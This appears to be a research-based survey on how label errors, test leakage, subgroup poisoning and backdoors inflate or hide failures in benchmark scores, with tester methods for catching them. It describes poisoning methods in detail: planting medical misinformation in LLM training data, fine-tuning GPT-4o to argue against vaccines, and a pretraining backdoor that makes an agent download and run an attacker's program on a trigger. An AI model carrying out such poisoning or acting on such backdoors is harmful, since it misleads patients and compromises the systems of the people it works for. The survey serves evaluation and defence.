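SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 such tasks, drawn from real software projects. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that three annotators reviewed each task and puts the remaining error rate at 5–10%. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI engineers later examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that required details the task description did not mention. That figure applies only to this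 selection of difficult tasks, but it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

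### Test items that leak into the training data

Evaluation data can also inflate a score when every label is right, if the model has already learned from the test items. Suppose that a share d of the test items has leaked into the training data, and that the model is right on a share m of those and a share a of the new ones. Then

measured accuracy = a + d × (m − a).

In RVL-CDIP, 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training data, such as the same form filled in with other values. LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% on all the test pages and 93.0% on those without a known copy, so it scored about 98.1% on the duplicated pages. To check whether the duplicated pages were simply easier, Larson and Leach used image models that had never seen the training data, and these did about equally well on both groups. For models trained on corrected labels, they attribute 0.9 to 3.1 points of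 accuracy to the duplicates.

Splitting the data again would not have helped. The validation data had almost the same share of duplicates as the test data, so the copies must have entered when somebody assembled the collection. Duplicates have to stay in the same part of the split or be removed from the collection. Finding them takes more than a search for identical files. Larson and Leach used a neural network to find the ten training pages most similar to each test page, then compared the printed structure and text of each pair. On pairs they had judged by hand, this method found 82.9% of the duplicates without a false match.

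Language models learn from so much public text that leaks are hard to prevent. OpenAI tested three models from different companies on SWE-bench Verified, and each could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording for some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, so they could reject an honest solution. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software release in which that parameter had appeared, which suggests that it passed the faulty tests from memory.

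Corrected labels can show whether a model has memorized a test's answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) concerns a test in which a model chooses the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Reviewers changed the answers to 211 items. A model that had memorized the published answers should have lost points on these items, but GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5. This is good evidence that the model wasn't repeating the published answers, though only for items whose published answers were wrong.

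### When the ranking of models survives

A test set with wrong labels can still show which of several models is best if the noise is symmetric. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2024) defines symmetric noise as noise in which every label has the same chance of changing to any other class. With two classes, measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e) × a, where e is the share of wrong labels and a is true accuracy. Measured accuracy therefore rises with true accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With c classes, the factor in front of a becomes 1 − e × c/(c − 1), so with ten classes the ranking would hold even if almost 90% of the labels were wrong. The finding that the ImageNet rankings held at the actual error rates fits this argument, even though those errors were not symmetric.

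Noise in the test labels makes the models harder to tell apart. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, a true accuracy difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.6, and detecting it takes at least 50% more test items.

The argument fails when models differ in how often they repeat the wrong labels. Suppose model A is one point more accurate than model B on correctly labelled items and repeats 30% of the wrong labels, while B repeats 70%. A is better on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled items, but the test counts a repeated wrong label as a correct answer. If a share e of the labels is wrong, A's measured lead in points is (1 − e) × 1 − e × 40, which becomes negative once e exceeds 2.4%. At 5%, B appears to lead by about one point.

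Real label errors are seldom symmetric. Jakubik and colleagues point out that people are more likely to mistake a donkey for a horse than for a car, and more likely to mislabel a blurred picture than a clear one. Errors concentrated in one class penalize the model that is best at that class. An attacker has even less reason to spread errors evenly. Even with a correct ranking, a buyer knows only which model is better, not whether either is good enough to use.

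### Searching for wrong labels with confident learning

Confident learning, the method that Northcutt and colleagues used, looks for items on which a model confidently disagrees with the label. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every item has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
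2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the items with its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count an item as probably belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
4. Make a table of recorded labels against probable classes and adjust the counts to the number of items with each label. The share of items off the diagonal is the estimated error rate.
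5. In each off-diagonal cell, flag the estimated number of items, starting with those for which the probable class beats the recorded one by the widest margin.
6. Have people check the flagged items.

Suppose the average predicted probability of spam among emails labeled "spam" is 0.80, which makes 0.80 the threshold for spam. An email labeled "legitimate" with a spam probability of 0.85 is counted in the cell for spam labeled as legitimate. One with a probability of 0.75 is not, even though its probability is above 0.5. Using a separate threshold for each class compensates for models that are generally more confident about some classes than others.

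Confident learning saves a lot of work when errors are scattered. In an expert review of ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found that a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely as an unflagged one to have a wrong label. But the method is poor at finding shared label errors, because the model that checks the labels has learned from the same labels. On the RVL-CDIP test set, a full review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages, while confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models. An attacker who consistently mislabels one kind of item would cause the same problem.

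A model that was not trained on the suspect labels is better for checking them. It could be a general-purpose model or a small one trained only on data from a trusted source. If it is less accurate, it will flag more correct labels as wrong, but it has not been trained to repeat this dataset's errors.

### Relabelling a random sample

People should also relabel a random sample, including items no method has flagged. In the ImageNet review, experts found something wrong with 16% of the unflagged labels, which raised the estimated error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of these images fitted two labels, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clear replacement label.

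Starting from the models' mistakes is an efficient way to find wrong labels that penalize good models, but it misses any wrong label that all the models reproduce. For its own audit, *Jais 3* collected every item that at least one of several strong models got wrong. Something similar may have happened with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI began with an automatic filter that examined the models' attempts and failures, and its engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one.

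The tester can make the sample more efficient by drawing it from the items where the harm could be hidden. A tester worried about inflated recall should sample from the items that both the label and the model call negative. In the earlier example there are 9,055 of these, including the 100 hidden positives. Suppose the tester relabels 500 of them and finds five positives. Each sampled item stands for about 18, so the estimate is 91 hidden positives and a true recall of 855/991, or 86%. With only five finds, the true number of hidden positives could plausibly be between about 30 and 210, which puts recall between 77% and 92%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the reported 95% is too high.

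Reviewers should relabel blind, seeing neither the recorded label nor the model's answer. The ImageNet crowd workers were asked whether the recorded label, the suggested label, both or neither fitted each picture. They chose a replacement for 24.7% of the flagged images, while experts did so for only 17.7%, often because the experts thought neither label fitted. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers judged each flagged task for themselves before seeing the automatic analysis.

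Reviewers also need written definitions of the categories. RVL-CDIP had none, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and another team might distinguish letters from memos differently. Even with definitions, a sample can miss patterns. Their earlier sample of 16,000 training pages gave an error rate of 8.1%, while the full review found 9.0% under the same definition. Some inconsistencies, such as press releases in two different categories, became obvious only after reviewers had seen many pages.

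Testers can estimate how often reviewers make mistakes by mixing in hidden control items, whose correct labels are known for certain and which reviewers can't recognize. Suppose a reviewer gets 4% of the controls wrong and disagrees with 6% of the recorded labels. If there are two classes and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the label errors, the estimated share of wrong labels is (6% − 4%) / (1 − 2 × 4%), or about 2.2%. Without the controls, the tester would have reported 6%. The controls should include the difficult cases and the groups an attacker would most want to hide, because a reviewer who is reliable on easy items may still share the original labellers' misconception about one type of fraud.

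The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used a language model to check suspected label errors in the test data of HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot replies. The model confirmed 191 errors among 8,552 pairs, and correcting them raised another model's measured accuracy from 68.45% to 69.18%. But *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Control items can reveal this weakness before anyone relies on the judge.

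### Building a trusted set

Relabelling can correct the labels on test items the tester already has, but somebody else may have controlled the collection those items came from. A trusted set is a small collection whose origin and labels the tester has checked independently. Ideally, the items come from another source, other people label them, and the evidence for the labels doesn't depend on the original system. For fraudulent invoices, that evidence could be the outcome of bank investigations instead of the mail archive's old markings. For malware, agreement between several antivirus products is weaker evidence than it seems if the products copy one another's labels.

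The tester should remove near-copies of training items from the set, keep it away from anyone who trains or tunes the model, and record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that would reveal any later change. Each use of the set to choose between models makes it a little less independent, so the tester should keep some items in reserve.

The ranking of models reversed on the 1,002 pages that Larson and Leach gathered from other sources. SigLIP 2, a general image model that never trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 54.0% on the original test and 93.1% on the new pages. Seven image models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 88.7% to 92.8% on the original test, but only 61.4% to 71.2% on the new pages.

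A model may score lower on a trusted set because the old test labels were wrong, because the new data differs in style, age or difficulty, or both. After training on corrected labels, the seven image models were still 9 to 20 points worse on the new pages than on the test set, so the original labels explain only part of their failure. To separate the causes, the tester can relabel a sample of the old test set to the same standard as the trusted set. If the score also falls on the relabelled items, the old labels had inflated it. If it falls only on the new source, the model may have trouble with unfamiliar data.

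## Testing the groups and subjects that an average covers up

Once the test labels are reliable, the tester can check which kinds of input the model gets wrong. Some poisoning makes a model fail on ordinary inputs of one kind, as with the malware detector that missed a single family. Unlike a backdoor, this poisoning needs no trigger, so ordinary test data can reveal the failure if the data includes enough inputs of the affected kind and the tester scores them separately.

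### How an attacker poisons one group

In the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker can add examples to the training data but can't see or change those already there. The attacker has a separate collection of similar data and works in three steps:

1. Sort the collection into groups. One method uses recorded features, such as a combination of race and age bracket. The other trains a neural network on the collection, takes the numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each example, and uses a clustering algorithm to put examples with similar numbers together.
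2. Pick a group and copy some of its examples.
3. Give all the copies the same wrong label and add them to the victim's training data.

If a group is distinct enough, a model can learn the wrong answer for it while its other answers stay mostly the same. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues added 126 mislabelled images to 25,000 training images from CIFAR-10, and the error rate on the attacked group rose by about 74 percentage points. The added images were only 0.5% of the training data, but they were about as numerous as the group's genuine images.

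Collateral damage, the fall in accuracy outside the group, averaged 1.3 points for the five worst-hit groups in this model. If the group makes up 0.5% of the test images and collateral damage is 1.3 points, overall accuracy falls by about 1.7 points, with only 0.4 from the group itself. A similar attack on film reviews raised one group's error rate by 50.6 points, and collateral damage never exceeded one point.

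The attacks generally harmed large models more than small ones. With the same relative amount of poison, the worst-hit CIFAR-10 group lost 35 points in a small network and 74 in a large one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more rules that apply to only one group. That would fit the finding that the most accurate document classifiers were the best at repeating wrong labels.

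Clusters were usually easier to attack than groups based on recorded features. In a model that predicts income from census data, the worst-hit cluster lost 66.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the worst-hit recorded group lost 25. But attacks on recorded groups can also do serious harm. The income model's accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The accuracy of a model that predicts gender from photographs fell from 100% to 60% for people over 60 in the dataset's Latino and Middle Eastern category, although its input was only pixels, with no record of age or race. The photograph result probably comes from very few test images, since the fall was exactly 40 points at all three levels of poison.

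### Defences that remove suspicious examples

Jagielski and colleagues tried five published defences, and none worked reliably. One of them, TRIM, trains a model, removes the training examples that fit it worst, and repeats the process. On the face data it eliminated 48 points of damage to one group, but the damage to another rose from 24 to 26 points. TRIM can backfire when an attack succeeds, because the model has learned the attacker's label for the group. The group's genuine examples then fit worst, so TRIM removes them and keeps the poisoned ones. The researchers even gave TRIM the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

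Another defence, activation clustering, looks for unusual clusters in a network's internal representation. It found every poisoned face but also threw out 25.7% of the training data, and it reduced the damage only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

Suppose n training examples fall into k distinct groups, and the learning algorithm decides its answer for each group only from that group's examples. Jagielski and colleagues proved that an attacker then needs at most n/k poisoned examples to leave the algorithm with no better than an even chance of learning what it would have learned from clean data. The smallest group has at most n/k examples, and if the attacker adds an equal number with the opposite label, nothing in the data shows which half of the group is genuine.

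The proof covers only defences that use no human knowledge. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set could get around this limit, but building one requires some idea of which groups an attacker might choose. Real networks were also less fragile than the theory allows, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as many poisoned examples as genuine ones.

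### Attacks on a single input

In a targeted attack, the group may be a single input. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) showed that such an attack can leave no trace in the curves that developers watch during training. The attacker wanted a network to classify one photograph of a bird as a dog, so they altered photographs of dogs almost imperceptibly and left their labels correct. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 on data with 0.5% poison and 72 on data with 5%. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in all three sets, and the curves were indistinguishable. A developer would have had to test that particular photograph of a bird to see the effect of the poison. None of the clean networks classified it as a dog, but some of those with 0.5% poison did, and so did almost all of those with 5%.

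Such attacks may be less effective outside the laboratory. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated several published attacks under more ordinary conditions. The feature collision attack succeeded 92% of the time in a setting close to the original. With a more common training method and random cropping and flipping of the training images, its success rate dropped to 51%. When the researchers instead mirrored the target image, the rate dropped to 7%. They also tested six attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time, and the other five succeeded less than 3% of the time.

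These results are a good reason not to assume that a published attack would work on a real system. They are less reassuring about subpopulation attacks, which Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test. The attackers in their tests could make only tiny changes to correctly labelled images, and most had to make the model misclassify one particular picture. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the attacker used plainly wrong labels, and the damage extended to pictures the attacker had never seen.

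*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates in a different setup. The researchers used the method behind Witches' Brew, again with 1% poison and networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They tried to get each of 100 photographs of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. This average understates the danger for most of the 900 combinations of photograph and class, and greatly overstates it for a minority. The attack succeeded in every trial for 58.67% of the combinations, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

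To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often the networks classified each image correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images with the best records and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the worst. They advise defenders to protect the images with the worst records first, for example by manual inspection.

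An image's record on clean networks is a limited guide to its vulnerability. If clean networks usually misclassify the image, a successful attack may only replace one wrong answer with another. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, the correlation between this record and the success of the Witches' Brew attack was −0.14, so the record is a weak predictor for a typical image. On a second dataset, with 500 training images per class, it did not predict vulnerability consistently. Compiling the record also requires clean training data, which a buyer seldom has.

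A tester can still list particular inputs whose misclassification would benefit someone, such as a competitor's installation file or a wanted person's face. Each should be tested in the exact form the system will receive, because an attack that works on one photograph may fail on its mirror image. Similar inputs are also worth testing, because an attacker with several targets has a reason to choose ones that resemble each other. Jagielski and colleagues found that the Witches' Brew attack succeeded on 13.4% of its targets when they came from one cluster and on 7.2% when they were random images of one class.

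### When the group is a subject

For a language model, the group can be a subject such as vaccines. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as reporting that one million tokens of vaccine misinformation, spread over 2,000 articles among 100 billion training tokens, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

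According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, an OpenAI model wrote 50,000 of the articles for less than $100. At that price, 2,000 would cost less than $4.

The benchmark results and the harm results probably differ because the researchers measured them in different ways. The medical benchmarks cover many subjects, with few questions on each, and ask the model to choose between fixed answers. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 exam questions from all of medicine. To measure harm, Alber and colleagues had the models continue phrases such as "side effects of" followed by a vaccine or another medical term, and people read hundreds of the resulting passages. A model may choose the right answer from a list and still write something misleading in its own text.

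The models were small, with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions. They probably did little better than guessing on many exam questions, in which case poisoning could not have lowered their scores much. Equal benchmark results would be stronger evidence if the clean models had done well. It is also unclear if such a small share of poison would have the same effect on a much larger model. Alber and colleagues tried to reduce the harm with a warning in the prompt, relevant abstracts from the medical literature, and further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers, but none of these significantly reduced the harmful content.

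An automatic check of the output worked better. A language model extracts each medical claim from a passage as two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". A second model finds the closest matching terms in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such relations drawn from the medical literature. If the graph does not contain the claim, the program flags it as potentially harmful. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

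The check would perform worse in normal use than these figures suggest. Together with its accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of a model's answers were harmful, about 8% of the answers it flagged would be harmful. The check can reduce how much people have to read, but a flag is weak evidence that any single answer is harmful.

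### A poisoned medical assistant with nearly normal exam scores

The poisoning is much heavier in Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 answers about hospital patients. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. One version learned from normal answers to the question of whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine. The other learned from answers that gave medical-sounding reasons against it. On notes from about 200 other patients, the clean version recommended the vaccine in 99.5% of cases and the poisoned version in 20.4%. On three medical benchmarks, the same two versions were much closer:

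| Benchmark | Clean version | Poisoned version | Difference in points | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.93% | 78.87% | −3.06 | 3.09 |
| MedMCQA | 73.58% | 69.88% | −3.70 | 1.94 |
| PubMedQA | 64.30% | 62.30% | −2.00 | 4.23 |

The margins in the table are calculated from the standard errors that Yang and colleagues report, assuming the two scores are independent. The fall on MedQA is just within its margin, but a paired comparison would probably have a smaller margin, which the fall might exceed. The fall on MedMCQA is almost four standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Yang and colleagues call the differences negligible, which slightly understates them.

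Even so, an outsider could conclude little from a difference of a few points. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs or unnecessary scans, each time with a clean version for comparison. The three clean versions scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, a wider gap than any in the table. The version poisoned to recommend unnecessary scans scored higher than its clean version on all three benchmarks. A buyer who receives only the poisoned model also has no clean version to compare it with.

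Yang and colleagues trained the poisoned version on 1,000 answers, all of them poisoned. This simulates a dishonest supplier who fine-tunes a model and passes it on, whereas the attacker in Alber and colleagues' study plants a few pages in a huge public collection. When Yang and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect grew with the share of poisoned ones. It levelled off when about 75% of the answers were poisoned for CT scans and X-rays, but kept growing for vaccines. The fall from 99.5% to 20.4% therefore doesn't show what a very small share of poisoned answers would do.

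Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the weights, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B, a model with public weights, on data with 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned answers. This kind of fine-tuning adds small matrices to the model, and the largest weights in those matrices tended to be bigger when more of the answers were poisoned. They point out that nobody can tell whether one model's weights are unusually large without a baseline. Large weights may also mean only that training moved the model far from its earlier behaviour, which fine-tuning on clean data can do too. Shrinking the largest weights reduced the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72%, but the method worked less well on attacks that were stronger to begin with.

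### Choosing the groups before looking at the results

Every model does worse on some groups than on others, so a tester who searches long enough will find one that looks alarming. The tester should therefore write down the groups before seeing any scores. The easiest groups to start with are those defined by recorded features, alone and in combination. Clustering adds groups that nobody has recorded. The tester should cluster with a network that has not learned from the suspect data, and preferably with several, because the attacker may have used a different network to find clusters. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the one they attacked, average damage to the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points, evidently because groups that are distinct to one network are less distinct to another.

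It also helps to ask who would benefit if the model failed on a particular group, such as the senders of one type of fraudulent invoice.

Smaller groups make it easier to isolate the damage but contain fewer test items. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters instead of 100, the attacks were about as effective, but some clusters had no test images. If an important group has too few items, the tester should either collect more or list the group as untested in the test report.

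Searching the results for groups on which the model does badly is still useful if the tester first splits the test data in two. The tester can then look for such groups in one half and use the other to check whether the model really does badly on them.

### How many items to test, and how to report the worst group

Suppose an unpoisoned model is wrong on 10% of the items in each of 100 groups, and the tester has 20 items from each group. If the tester treats five or more errors in a group as a warning, each group has a 4.3% chance of giving a false alarm, so about four of the 100 groups will give one.

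The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% across 100 groups allows each group a risk of only 0.05%, which raises the limit from five errors to eight. The table shows the chance that a group reaches the limit.

| Model's true error rate on the group | 5 or more errors in 20 | 8 or more errors in 20 | 16 or more errors in 60 |
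|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the other groups | 4.3% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 76% | 23% | 76% |
| 84%, a rise of 74 points | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Twenty items per group are enough to find a failure as severe as the one in CIFAR-10, even with the correction. To have a good chance of finding a rise of 20 points, the tester needs about 60 per group. To collect fewer items overall, the tester can start with 20 per group and the lower limit of five errors, then collect new items only for the groups that reach that limit. The second round will usually rule out the few false alarms, but about a quarter of the groups with a 30% error rate will have fewer than five errors in the first round and be missed.

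The test report should give the result for the worst group next to the overall score, with the number of items and a confidence interval. Jagielski and colleagues report the damage to the worst group and the average damage to the worst five and worst ten, which shows whether a bad result is isolated. But when there are many small groups, the worst result is partly due to chance. In the example with 100 unpoisoned groups of 20 items, each with a true error rate of 10%, the worst group would typically have five or six errors, a rate of 25% to 30%. Testing that group again on new items corrects for this.

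A high error rate on one group doesn't prove poisoning, because some groups are harder than others. The buyer can compare the model with one trained on different data. If both models do badly on the group, the group is probably hard, or its test labels are wrong. If only the suspect model does badly, poisoning becomes more plausible. Either way, the buyer shouldn't use the model for that group until its results there improve.

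### Writing open-ended tests

Someone testing a language model should choose subjects on which an attacker might want to mislead its users, such as vaccines, a particular drug or a political candidate, and similar subjects that an attacker would have little reason to target. If the model gives worse advice about one drug than about comparable ones, the problem is more likely to be specific to that drug than a general lack of medical knowledge.

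The questions should ask for advice or an explanation, as real users would, and should come in several wordings. When Yang and colleagues reworded the questions put to the poisoned GPT-4o, the attacks' success rate fell by about 43% on average. When they also used reworded questions to train the poisoned model, the rate fell by only about 10%. A test with a single wording could miss a behaviour that another wording would trigger.

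People who know the subject should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Poisoned answers can be persuasive, because the model has learned to give reasons as well as a conclusion. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones and reported an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would score far higher, so the figure is probably the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 recognized, but it is still a reason to test an AI grader before relying on it.

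Here too, the tester needs a reference model, because a low rate of vaccine recommendations alone doesn't show that anyone has tampered with a model. Before any poisoning, the models that Yang and colleagues tested recommended the vaccine for between 8% and 100% of the same patients.

The tester needs more answers to detect a smaller effect. Ten patients would be enough to distinguish a model that recommends the vaccine 20% of the time from one that almost always does. The 4.8% increase that Alber and colleagues found is much harder to detect. Suppose 20% of a clean model's answers are harmful. If the increase is 4.8 percentage points, the tester needs about 1,200 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is a relative increase, from 20% to about 21%, the tester needs about 28,000 from each.

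Few testers can pay experts to read that much about every subject on the list. An automatic check can compare the models instead, even if many of its flags are wrong, because the false alarms affect both models. If the knowledge-graph check made errors at the same rates as in its original test, it would need about 12,000 answers from each model to detect an increase of 4.8 percentage points. People would then need to read only a sample of the flagged answers to find out whether the extra flags come from real harm.

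## Testing for hidden triggers

Scoring groups and subjects separately doesn't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor changes the model's output only when the input contains the trigger. The tester has to add the trigger to an input, but only the attacker knows for certain what the trigger is.

### How one model learns two tasks

Gu and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2017 under the name BadNets, explained it with an imaginary design that combines two networks. One does the ordinary task and the other looks for the trigger. A final layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second detects the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's answer. An attacker can't add a network to a design the customer has chosen, so Gu and colleagues asked whether a single network could learn both jobs from poisoned examples.

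Researchers trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits, using data in which some images had one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a wrong label chosen by the attacker. They did this for all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. The networks gave the attacker's digit for at least 99.91% of test images with the bright pixel. On unaltered images, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell.

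A simple model shows why the two tasks hardly compete. Logistic regression gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one:

score for class k = b_k + Σ w_kj × x_j,

where x_j is the brightness of pixel j, w_kj is the weight that the model has learned for that pixel and class, and b_k is a constant. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner is dark in every ordinary image, so x_j is zero there. Whatever weights the model gives to the corner pixels, they add nothing to the scores of ordinary images. When the trigger lights up the corner, the same weights raise the score of the attacker's class. The model can therefore fit the poisoned examples with weights that the ordinary task doesn't use.

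Large networks seem to do something similar, though they separate the tasks less neatly. In a network that classified street signs, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a model type's memorization capacity as the number of additional, irrelevant sets of inputs that it can memorize while still classifying normal inputs correctly. Triggered images count as irrelevant because they practically never occur naturally. The paper proves that a backdoor attack is possible exactly when this capacity is above zero for the inputs that a trigger produces.

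A model may learn a backdoor more easily than its intended task. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that an image classifier usually fitted the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones, probably because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while cats and trucks vary.

A backdoor can still reduce accuracy on the ordinary task. The street-sign network had an average accuracy of 90.0% without poisoning and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it, depending on which sticker was the trigger. With a picture of a bomb as the sticker, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a tester who scored each class separately might have become suspicious. All three backdoors made the network classify more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

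### Backdoors and random label errors side by side

Khan and Abusaqer tested both backdoors and random label errors on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), so the two can be compared directly. For the backdoors, they added a white square, three pixels wide, to the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and labelled them all as one fixed class. For the label errors, they mislabelled the same shares at random. Each cell in the last three columns lists the results for 5%, 10% and 20% poisoning.

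| Data and classifier | Accuracy without poisoning | Change with random wrong labels, in points | Change with a backdoor, in points | Attack success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | −2.40 / −4.15 / −7.05 | +0.05 / −0.25 / −0.25 | 98.6% / 98.9% / 98.8% |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | −2.75 / −3.55 / −4.95 | −0.70 / +0.15 / −1.15 | 99.6% / 99.6% / 99.6% |
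| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | −0.55 / −0.35 / −0.75 | +0.05 / −0.30 / −0.50 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | −1.90 / −3.20 / −5.00 | −0.65 / −0.45 / −0.95 | 96.7% / 98.8% / 98.7% |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | −5.15 / −6.60 / −6.00 | −0.50 / −0.25 / −3.30 | 99.3% / 99.5% / 99.4% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | −0.70 / −0.60 / −0.20 | 0.00 / −0.70 / −0.10 | 99.2% / 100% / 100% |

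The random forest lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy under either attack. The standard error of an accuracy of 94.75% on 2,000 test images is about 0.5 points, so a buyer couldn't distinguish such changes from chance. Scattered errors probably cancel out when the trees vote, but the poisoned images all train the trees to give the same wrong answer.

The forest also had nearly perfect attack success rates and the highest accuracy of the three classifiers on both datasets, with or without poisoning. A buyer who chose among the backdoored models by accuracy would have picked it.

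The size of a drop in performance also does not identify the attack. On the clothing data, the support vector machine lost 3.3 points with a 20% backdoor, about as much as logistic regression lost with 10% wrong labels. Clothing often fills more of the picture than a digit does, so the corner pixels may have mattered for the ordinary task too. The poisoning also removed a fifth of the correctly labelled images.

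The lowest poisoning rate in these experiments is still high, at 400 of 8,000 images, and the trigger is easy to see. The results show that accuracy is a poor indicator of a working backdoor, but they don't establish how few poisoned examples an attacker needs.

### A backdoor from wrong labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels without altering any training images. FLIP chooses which labels to change so that training on the unaltered images updates the network's parameters in much the same direction as training on images containing the trigger would.

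When researchers changed 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, the network trained on them classified 99.4% of truck images with a faint wave pattern as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 90.68%, compared with 92.38% for a network trained on the correct labels. With 300 changed labels, the attack succeeded 54.9% of the time and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The result depends on the trigger and the model. With 1,000 changed labels, a trigger of three altered pixels worked only 21.2% of the time, and the wave pattern worked 48.0% of the time on a different network, VGG-19. Labelling randomly chosen trucks as deer was far less effective and took about ten times as many labels. The danger therefore comes mainly from people who can choose which labels to change, such as colluding annotators, rather than from careless labelling.

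### Backdoors in language models

The same thing can happen in language models, where the attacker may want the model to take an action instead of predicting a wrong class. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied agents that turn a user's request into commands for the computer to run. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Three further stages, all on clean data, turned each model into an agent.

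The poisoning was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. In the other, it was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which might occur on the computers of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 requests with the trigger, running each request 32 times. The table shows averages over three training runs.

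| Model size | File path, one try | File path, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
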